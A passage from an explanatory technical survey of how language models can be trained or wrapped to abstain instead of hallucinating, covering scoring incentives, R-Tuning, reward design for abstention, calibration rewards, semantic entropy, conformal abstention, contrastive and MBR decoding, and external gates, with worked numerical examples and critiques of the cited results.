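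In February 2026 they tried the idea on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The code's instructions, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They first asked the questions without mentioning any scoring rule. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its answers were consistent. The system returned the first answer if they were consistent and "I don't know" if they weren't.

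The table gives the results as percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the paper's rounded scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

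The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered the accuracy of all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. If grading subtracted one point for each error, the check would improve every model's score, even though the models weren't told about the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The version with the check now scored higher for every model at every penalty. When the penalty was 0, however, abstaining was pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The gains of one or two percentage points at that penalty are therefore evidence that choosing between two answers helps, not that abstaining does.

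Stating the rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The effect of an instruction on abstention is clearer in a smaller comparison. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on the same questions, first without a rule and then with instructions that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should guess if unsure.

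| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

One added instruction almost eliminated GPT-5-mini's abstentions, with no change to its weights or output layer. The model seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, since it was right on 43% of the questions it answered in the first run but on only about 9% of the additional ones it answered when told to guess. Its accuracy was lower than o4-mini's in the first run and higher in the second, so abstaining had lowered its ranking on the usual accuracy score.

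Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on tests with open rubrics and still guess too often in ordinary conversations, because users rarely state a confidence threshold. The categories of correct, wrong and abstaining also leave out hedged answers such as "probably in March".

### Training on examples of not knowing

As Kang, Wallace and colleagues found, training examples can teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had already proposed a way to build such examples, which first separates the questions the model knows from those it doesn't:

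1. The model answers every question in the training set.
2. If its answer matches the correct one, the question goes into a "certain" set. Otherwise it goes into an "uncertain" set.
3. The researchers add a question to each example about whether the model is sure of its answer, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
4. They train the model on these examples with the usual next-token loss.

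In the main version, uncertain examples keep their correct answers, so the model learns to give an answer and then express doubt about it. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, which is closer to abstention.

To test the method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues ranked a model's answers by confidence and calculated the average precision, which is high when correct answers rank above wrong ones. They compared R-Tuning with ordinary training on models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using familiar and unfamiliar topics from two datasets. R-Tuning did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but most gains were small. Only the largest model gained more than three points, with gains of 10 to 17 points in three of its four tests. R-Tuning can do little when a model knows almost none of the answers, and on MMLU's four-option questions the smallest model scored about 25% with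 either method, as random guessing would.

The division into certain and uncertain questions can also be wrong. A model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time, and R-Tuning will then label the question as certain. The researchers also tried a version that doesn't use the correct answers. It asks the model each question ten times and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. This version generally scored better than the original, though it can label a question as certain when the model repeats the same mistake ten times.

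Average precision doesn't show how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining. *TruthRL*, a later paper, provides some evidence from its own version of R-Tuning, which sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if none was right. For Qwen2.5-7B without supporting documents, this reduced wrong answers from 61% to 11% of questions on average over four benchmarks, but correct answers also fell from 23% to 10%. R-Tuning can therefore make a model abstain on many questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. However, *TruthRL* promotes a competing method, and the original version of R-Tuning might have done better.

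### How rewards can remove abstention

In reinforcement fine-tuning, a checker scores the model's own answers to determine the rewards. Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that the standard form of this training made models less likely to refuse to answer unanswerable questions. They tested four models on two sets of unanswerable maths problems and one set of unanswerable factual questions, and every model's refusal rate fell substantially on every set. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 30% to 8% on one of the maths sets.

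Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, explain how a reward can have this effect. Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. If a group contains only a wrong answer and an "I don't know", both get −1, so neither is better than average and the model learns nothing from comparing them. If the group also contains a correct answer, training makes both the wrong answer and the abstention less likely, so these comparisons can make abstaining less likely but never more likely.

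Wei and colleagues instead use a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In the first group, "I don't know" now scores above average and becomes more likely. The formula favours abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which matches the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1. For example, with one correct answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −0.25, so training makes the abstention more likely. This is an exception to Wei and colleagues' claim that a group with at least one correct answer discourages abstention, though they did find that abstention fell in such groups during training.

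They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on four sets of factual questions. The table gives Llama's average results without supporting documents. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Examples with correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
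| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two reinforcement runs are a good test of the incentive account, because they used the same model and training method with different rewards. The two-valued reward eliminated abstention and increased both correct and wrong answers. Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued reward cut wrong answers by two thirds but also lowered correct answers by 5.7 percentage points. For Qwen, the drop in correct answers was 10 points. With supporting documents, it was 7.8 points for Llama and 10.3 for Qwen.

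A drop in correct answers measures false abstention only indirectly, because training can also change what a model gets right. After training with the three-valued reward, average accuracy fell slightly in three of the four combinations of model and setting. In the fourth, Llama with documents, it rose from 37.7% to 44.4%.

Wei and colleagues measure truthfulness as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Their reward uses the same rule, which makes a good result more likely. But on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, both models still scored slightly below zero after training, with or without documents, while abstaining on every question would have scored zero.

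These experiments help explain why reinforcement learning can affect how a model responds to unanswerable questions even if the training data has none. A two-valued reward makes answering more likely on ordinary questions, and the model may carry this tendency over to unanswerable ones. Adding unanswerable questions to the training wouldn't help if abstentions still scored the same as errors, because every reply in the group would get −1 and the model would have nothing to learn from.

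### Choosing the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the rewards at 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones but varied the reward for abstaining, $r$. Answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so it pays only if

$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

Researchers used GRPO to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on medical entrance exam questions, each with four answers and an added "I don't know" option. The table shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order. The confidence thresholds follow from the formula.

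| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

In the first row, both models stopped abstaining, as the formula predicts. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time and earns −0.5 on average, so abstaining is never better than guessing.

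Granite abstained on every question at the highest reward for abstaining, 0.3, although this wasn't its best strategy. With a reward of 0, it had been right on about 71% of the questions it answered. The same pattern of answers at a reward of 0.3 would have earned 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.78 × 0.3, or about 0.32 points per question, compared with 0.30 for always abstaining. The difference is so small that training could easily fail to find the better strategy.

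Qwen's results show the loss of correct answers more clearly. Before training, but with the option to abstain, it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. At a reward of 0.3, both figures fell by about 17 percentage points. This is better than abstaining at random, which would have removed more than two correct answers for each wrong one. But a drop this large in correct answers is hard to reconcile with Jha and colleagues' conclusion that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

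Rewarding abstention did not make Granite abstain more on open-ended maths problems. Before training, it abstained on them only 0.03% of the time, even though it was prompted to answer only if certain. Training sampled eight answers to each problem, so at that rate only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention for the reward to reinforce. Errors still fell from 54% to 34%, but only because the model solved more problems.

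Jha and colleagues first trained Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", so that it would produce some abstentions for the reward to act on. After reinforcement learning, it got 35% of the maths problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Compared with the model trained by reward alone, it made 8 percentage points fewer errors but got 31 points fewer problems right. The results were even worse when they chose the examples based on which questions Granite had got wrong, as in R-Tuning, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues blame the high abstention rate after the first stage, about 60%, from which the model couldn't recover.

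### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach lets the model answer every question but trains it to state an accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, give an answer, and then give a number for its confidence. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

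The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

This is highest when $q = p$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an average score of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. With it, the best possible average is $p^2$, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

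Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their method substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions not seen in training. Their method also did better than separate classifiers trained to score the answers afterwards. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

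This reward doesn't teach a model to abstain. Since $p^2$ is never negative, a guess with an accurately stated confidence is never worse on average than a reply that scores 0. A model trained this way could still name a date for Ada Quill's birthday, as long as it added that its confidence was below 1%. That would be much more useful than a bare date, but a user could ignore the number. Because the model always answers, false abstentions occur only when someone sets a confidence threshold below which a system withholds the answer.

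### Whether incentives are the root cause

Base models hallucinate before developers train them with rewards or rank them on a leaderboard, so binary grading can't be the original cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute the origin of these errors to pretraining and their persistence to later training and tests that reward guessing. According to OpenAI's article, later stages should ideally remove the errors from pretraining but don't fully succeed.

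This answers the objection, since something can fail to correct a problem or make it worse without having caused it. It also means better grading wouldn't stop base models from guessing. Changing pretraining might, but Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM's magazine Think that this could have undesirable effects. Nobody fully understands why the standard loss works so well for generating whole documents, so a loss that favoured "I don't know" might make the model worse overall.

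The evidence that rewards affect abstention is strong, because researchers changed the reward and abstention changed with it. The evidence that public leaderboards make developers choose rewards that favour guessing is much weaker. The SimpleQA experiment shows that a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject a useful check, but not that any developer has done so. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

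Better incentives also leave many errors. After training with the three-valued reward, Llama still answered 20.5% of questions wrongly. Some of these errors are consistent with the reward, which makes answering worthwhile whenever a model is more than 50% sure, and on average 60% of Llama's answers were right. But on MuSiQue without documents, only 34% were right. Abstaining would have earned a higher reward on many of these questions, so Llama's remaining errors there must come from something other than the reward, such as poor information about which answers were wrong or a failure to learn to use it.

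## Measuring uncertainty during generation and withholding the answer

A developer can add a separate step that scores each answer for uncertainty and shows the answer to the user only if the uncertainty is below a threshold. Researchers call this selective prediction. It works even if the model always produces an answer, because the abstaining happens outside the model.

### Coverage, error and Chow's rule

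Let $s(x)$ be the confidence score for the answer to question $x$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. Two numbers describe how the system performs:

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr(s(x) \geq \tau), \qquad \text{error} = \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid s(x) \geq \tau)$$

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers error if the score is a good predictor of whether an answer is correct.

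Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 70% on another 30, and 20% on the last 30. The last column of the table counts 1 for each wrong answer and 0.4 for each abstention.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Error | Correct answers shown | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 35% | 65 | 35 |
| 95% and 70% groups | 70% | 16% | 59 | 23 |
| 95% group only | 40% | 5% | 38 | 26 |

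In the 1950s, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for choosing between answering and abstaining, for machines that read printed characters. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $d$ for an abstention, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above $1-d$. With $d = 0.4$ the threshold is 0.6, so the system should answer only the first two groups, the option with the lowest penalty in the table. The penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues is the same rule on a different scale, with $d = 1/(1+L)$.

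Chow's rule assumes that the system has access to the true probability that its answer is correct, but in practice it has only a score. If the score ranks answers in the same order as the true probabilities, the system can reach the same combinations of coverage and error, but the developer has to use data to choose the threshold.

### Three reasons for high entropy

An obvious score is the entropy of the next-token distribution:

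$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has the same probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The trouble is that a model can have several good tokens to choose from for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge. Suppose it gives three first tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on each of these requests:

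- "What is the capital of France?" The tokens are "Paris", "The" and "It", and all three begin a sentence that gives Paris as the answer.
- "Name a fruit." The tokens are "Apple", "Pear" and "Plum", and all three are right.
- "In which month was Ada Quill born?" The tokens are "March", "June" and "May", and at most one is right.

The entropy is 1.09 nats in all three cases, so a threshold low enough to block the guess about Ada Quill would also block the other two answers.

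*Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) uses the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness inherent in generation, which is useful when a model should be creative. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and is the kind associated with factual hallucinations. The paper tries to isolate epistemic uncertainty by accounting for how the candidate tokens' meanings are related.

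Averaging entropy over all the tokens in an answer can hide one uncertain token among many predictable ones. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for average token entropy on one benchmark with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model (0.5 is chance). SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with others sampled from the same model, scored 0.80.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with differences in wording by computing the entropy over meanings. Their method can control a system's answers as follows:

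1. The system samples several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues use ten.
2. A language model, or a smaller model trained for the purpose, checks whether one answer implies another and whether the second also implies the first. If both are true, the two answers go into the same group.
3. The system adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and divides by the total for all groups. If it can't see the model's probabilities, it uses the share of answers in each group instead.
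4. It computes the entropy of the groups.
5. If the entropy is above a threshold, it withholds the answer.

The formula in step 4 is the usual one, with a group $c$ in place of a token:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$$

Suppose that six of ten answers put Ada Quill's birthday on March 12, three on June 4 and one on May 20. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

$$\text{SE} = 0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.3 \times 1.204 + 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

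If all ten answers gave the same date in different words, the semantic entropy would be zero, but an entropy that treated each wording as a separate answer would still be $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

Semantic entropy depends on how the system samples. If each date were a single token with these probabilities at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would change them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The semantic entropy would drop to 0.59, although the model would contain no more information about Ada Quill. A threshold chosen at one temperature therefore doesn't carry over to another.

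Grouping answers by meaning also does not remove the uncertainty that arises when a question has several acceptable answers. "Apple" and "Pear" mean different things, so a request for a fruit can still produce high semantic entropy even when every answer is correct.

### How well it detects errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and maths word problems, and the models answered without supporting text. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over word sequences.

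Two alternatives to semantic entropy learn from examples. One shows the model its own answer alongside other candidates and measures the probability that it outputs "True", which scored 0.698. The other trains a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors. It scored 0.687, and did worse when the training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Semantic entropy doesn't depend on a training set in this way because it needs no labelled examples of errors.

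Some failures come from the grouping step. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The system put these in different groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although both were correct. A strict rule that separates answers differing only in detail makes the system withhold correct answers, but a loose rule could group contradictory answers together.

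For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else online about them. They split the text into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. Regenerating each sentence wouldn't have worked, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their job. The entropy score identified false claims better than GPT-4 did when asked whether each claim was likely to be true.

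Later tests are less favourable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, for example, reports a poor result for entropy on unanswerable questions. One likely reason is that a model can respond to such a question consistently, either by giving the same unsupported answer every time or by saying every time that nobody knows. The entropy is zero in both cases, so a system that uses it also needs to check the content of the answers.

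### A falsehood in every sample

If all ten answers give June 4, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$. This is the lowest possible value, whether June 4 is right or wrong. More samples help only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If a model gives one false date a probability of 0.95, all ten samples will agree on it about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). At 0.99, they will agree about 90% of the time.

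Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only "confabulations", which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. In their example, a model was asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and it gave the right mutation in some samples and the wrong one in others. A model would normally repeat a misconception it had learned from many web pages every time. Sebastian Farquhar says in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

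They also argue that confabulations must be a large share of all errors, because semantic entropy, which detects only confabulations, predicted errors better than methods that can also detect other kinds. The argument is indirect, since the other methods may just have been poor detectors. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* notes that prompting a model repeatedly measures its confidence in itself, and presents a new technique for finding confident but wrong answers.

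### The University of Miami method

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, extend semantic entropy by asking how reliable the probabilities of the sampled answers are. They borrow mathematics from quantum physics but run it on an ordinary computer. The steps are:

1. Sample several answers and record the probability of each one.
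2. Turn these probabilities into a smooth curve, and build a quantum-style system that has this curve as one of its possible states.
3. Change the system slightly and calculate how much its states shift. A large shift near an answer's probability gives that answer a high uncertainty, $U$.
4. Adjust each probability. If the original value is $p$, the new value is the $q$ that maximises

$$-\ln\left(q^2 + (1-q)^2\right) - \frac{\lambda}{U}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

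5. Group the answers by meaning and compute $-\ln \sum_c p(c)^2$, a variant known as Rényi entropy.

The first term in step 4 is highest at $q = 0.5$. The second penalises moving $q$ away from $p$, using KL, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. This penalty is weaker when $U$ is high, so uncertain probabilities move further towards 0.5. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, the formula in step 5 gives 0.78 nats before any adjustment, compared with 0.90 for ordinary semantic entropy.

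In the paper's worked example, a model answers the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" ten times. Five answers are Saudi Arabia, and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq get one each. The final entropy is lower apparently because the formula changed, although the paper presents the drop as a benefit of accounting for uncertainty. Ordinary semantic entropy, converted to nats, is 0.52. Rényi entropy is 0.23 before the adjustment and 0.30 after it, so the adjustment raises the value. The paper also describes Saudi Arabia's probability as higher after the adjustment, but in its table the probability falls from 0.89 to 0.86.

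The starting figure of 0.89 is questionable because the calculation adds the model's probability for "Saudi Arabia", 0.58, once for each of the five times the answer appeared. If we count each distinct answer once, its share falls to 0.61 and the ordinary semantic entropy more than doubles, to 1.24. The question is also open-ended, since Kuwait and Qatar are reasonable answers.

Vipulanandan and colleagues ran 116 experiments on eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, including versions compressed to use less memory. They report that their method beat the alternatives, including semantic entropy, more often than not. Their main results are win rates, which show how often a method won but not by how much. In the captions to the detailed results, they describe their method as as good as the others or better. They acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

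Step 3 makes small changes to a mathematical description of the answers' probabilities but doesn't change the language model. The method therefore adds no evidence about whether an answer is true, and it can't detect a falsehood that the model repeats with a high and stable probability.

The researchers have so far built a score that another program could use to withhold an answer. It does not teach a model to abstain, although press reports have described it that way. The Russian title of Finance.ua's *Ученые разработали метод, который может научить ИИ говорить «я не знаю»* presents the method as a way to teach AI to say "I don't know", but the article quotes one of the researchers describing this as an eventual goal. Such a model would tell the user that it was unsure, then list its most likely answers or ask for more context.

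### Meanings that the samples missed

Ten samples may not include every meaning a model could produce. If the model gave each of 365 dates the same probability, the true entropy would be $\ln 365$, or 5.90 nats, but the entropy estimated from ten samples could not exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats.

The singleton rate, which Kalai and colleagues apply to training data, also works on samples. In the 6, 3 and 1 example, it puts the chance that the next answer has a new meaning at 1/10. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives a related estimate of the total number of meanings:

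$$\widehat{K} = \frac{KN}{N - n_1}$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $N$ the number of samples and $n_1$ the number of groups with one member. In the example, the formula gives 3 × 10/9, or about 3.3. If every answer has a different meaning, the formula divides by zero, so the paper describes a version that uses another estimate in that case.

Estimates like these are unstable with so few samples, because one more or one fewer singleton changes them a lot. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a follow-up to the Miami work, pulls the estimate towards 0.5 when it depends heavily on singletons. In the paper's example of 15 answers to the oil question, three have meanings that appear only once, so the simple estimate is 3/15, or 0.200, and the corrected one is 0.204.

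The correction brings the estimate closer to the "true" value of 0.21, but that value comes from assuming 21 unseen meanings, each with a probability of 1%. The other experiments use artificial distributions and word counts from Shakespeare and Google, so the only evidence for language models is one illustration. If all the answers agree, no meaning appears exactly once, so the simple estimate of unseen meanings is zero even when the shared answer is false.

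### Setting the threshold with held-out data

A score can rank answers well and still be inaccurate as a probability. SelfCheckGPT had the 0.80 AUROC in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 29 percentage points on average. A developer who treated the score as the probability that an answer is correct would get far more or far fewer errors than intended.

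*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that sets the threshold for withholding an answer using questions with known answers that the developer has set aside. The method computes its score by sampling several responses and asking the same model how similar they are.

In its simplest form, the calculation only involves counting. Suppose the developer has $n$ held-out questions and wants the system to give a wrong answer to at most a share $\alpha$ of new questions. For each threshold $\tau$, let $W(\tau)$ be the number of held-out questions that the system would answer wrongly. Raising the threshold can only reduce $W$. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which

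$$\frac{W(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \leq \alpha$$

With 999 held-out questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, this allows at most 49 wrong answers. The extra 1 covers the possibility that the system gets the new question wrong, so there are at most 50 errors among all 1,000 questions. If the questions come from the same source and their order doesn't matter (an assumption called exchangeability), the new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being one of the errors is at most 5%. This bound holds even with a poor score, but the system then abstains more often.

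The guarantee limits wrong answers only as a share of all questions asked, including those on which the system abstains. A system that answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 49 of those wrong meets the 5% target, although almost half of its answers are wrong. The guarantee also covers only the average across questions, so the error rate can be 1% on popular topics and 30% on obscure ones if obscure questions are rare enough.

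Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report that the method kept errors within the chosen limit on sets of factual questions. On a set with long responses, it abstained much less often than a method that used answer probabilities. The two methods performed about equally well on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

### When new inputs don't resemble the held-out ones

The guarantee fails if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the held-out set. Suppose that with the chosen threshold, the system gives wrong answers to 2% of common questions and 40% of obscure ones. If 5% of the held-out questions are obscure, the overall rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, which is within the limit of 5%. If half of the users' questions are obscure, the rate is 21%. The users' questions are then not exchangeable with the held-out ones, even though the model and threshold are the same.

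Conformal abstention therefore doesn't solve the problem of out-of-distribution input, where a guarantee would be most useful. If developers know how much more common each type of question has become, they can give more weight to the matching held-out questions and recalculate the threshold. But this can't work for a type of input that never occurs in the held-out data. Developers could also use a detector like that of Ren and colleagues to reject unfamiliar inputs before looking at the answer, but the system would then decline some unfamiliar questions it could have answered.

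Semantic entropy may still rank answers usefully when the input is unfamiliar, even though the guaranteed error rate no longer holds. If the model responds to random characters by inventing something different each time, the entropy is high and the system withholds the answer. If it interprets "xqv 71" as a product code in every sample and describes the same imaginary printer, the entropy is low and the system shows the description. If every sample is a request for clarification, the entropy is also low, and the system correctly shows that reply. Farquhar and colleagues tested meaningful questions, so their results don't show how common each of these outcomes is.

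### Methods that choose a different answer

Some decoding methods use uncertainty to pick a better output but have no threshold below which they output nothing. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed one of the best known in *DoLa*, short for "decoding by contrasting layers". It applies the output layer to the network's final internal vector and also to the vector from an earlier layer, which gives two sets of probabilities for the next token. Each token's score is

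$$F(i) = \ln p_{\text{final}}(i) - \ln p_{\text{early}}(i)$$

The idea is that later layers contribute more factual knowledge, so a token whose probability rises from the earlier layer to the later one is more likely to be right. The method considers only tokens with a reasonably high final probability, because otherwise it would favor a token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million.

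Suppose a model is predicting the month of Ada Quill's birthday. The probability of "March" rises from 0.40 in an early layer to 0.44 in the final layer, while that of "June" rises from 0.02 to 0.16. DoLa would score "March" 0.10 and "June" 2.08, so the output would begin with "June". If the model never learned the date, this replaces one guess with another. DoLa can produce "I don't know" if the later layers raise the probability of "I", but the method doesn't cause this when all the dates are doubtful.

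Chuang and colleagues report that their method raises Llama models' scores by 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This is a substantial improvement on mistakes that semantic entropy tends to miss, because a popular misconception can appear in every sample. The method helps when the network has the right information but its usual output doesn't reflect it. It doesn't provide a way to withhold an answer.

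Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples several outputs and picks the one that agrees best with the others:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y, y_j)$$

Here $u(y, y_j)$ measures how similar two outputs are. If $u$ is 1 when the dates match and 0 otherwise, the dates that appeared 6, 3 and 1 times in the example score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the method outputs March 12.

*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for uncertainty about the model's parameters. Training could have produced many slightly different networks that fit the data about equally well, so the method combines outputs from several of them. Suppose a second version of the model gives March 12 once, June 4 twice and May 20 seven times. Over all 20 samples, the three dates score 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. The best score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 because the two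 versions disagree.

They use this score both to choose outputs and to decide when to abstain, so unlike DoLa, the method can withhold an answer. With a minimum score of 0.5, the system would answer March 12 if it had only the first version, but abstain if it had both. They found that the method could improve outputs without extra computation and worked better when the combined models gave more varied predictions. It could also reveal some falsehoods that a single model repeats in every sample if the other versions don't repeat them, though versions trained on the same misconception probably would.

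### External gates

A gate is a separate program that decides whether an answer may reach the user. The one in Hintsanen's paper combines three scores between 0 and 1:

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

$A$ is the level of agreement among three sampled answers. $P$ is the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a reworded version. $C$ is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if $S$ is above 0.55. The composite version also tells the model to abstain when evidence is lacking, and withholds the answer if the model abstains or the gate blocks it.

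Hintsanen tried this on 50 hand-written items. Ten had an answer in the supplied text, and ten had sources that contradicted each other. The other 30 had no answer in the text, and for ten of these the prompt also demanded a confident reply. The table gives the share of items on which each model answered when it should have abstained or, in one case, answered an answerable question wrongly.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
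|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Adding the gate to the instruction made no difference for the two GPT-4o models and prevented one error in 50 for GPT-3.5-turbo. These results provide only weak support for the paper's conclusion that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms.

The gate alone let through 70% of the items with conflicting sources on both GPT-4o models. The models picked one source and kept using it, so their answers were consistent and used words from the text. Semantic entropy has the same weakness, and counting shared words doesn't fix it when one of the sources is wrong. The lowest scores Hintsanen reports for the items with conflicting sources are $A = 0.67$, $P = 0.46$ and $C = 0.26$, which give $S = 0.54$, just below the limit.

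On the 100 questions without supporting text, the gate made every model abstain on at least 98, including GPT-3.5-turbo, which had often answered despite the instruction. Much of this abstention comes from the formula, because $C$ was always zero when there was no text. Even an answer that was identical in all three samples then needed a $P$ of at least 0.35 to pass, and an answer that only two samples agreed on needed at least 0.68. The formula would therefore also tend to block correct answers from memory. The test couldn't detect this, since a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

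Ackermann and Emanuilov's "licensing oracle" is a gate that checks claims against a store of facts, regardless of how confident the model is. It can therefore stop a falsehood that the model repeats in every sample, which a check for agreement between samples would miss. The question doesn't need to resemble the training data, provided that the gate can identify the claim in the answer.

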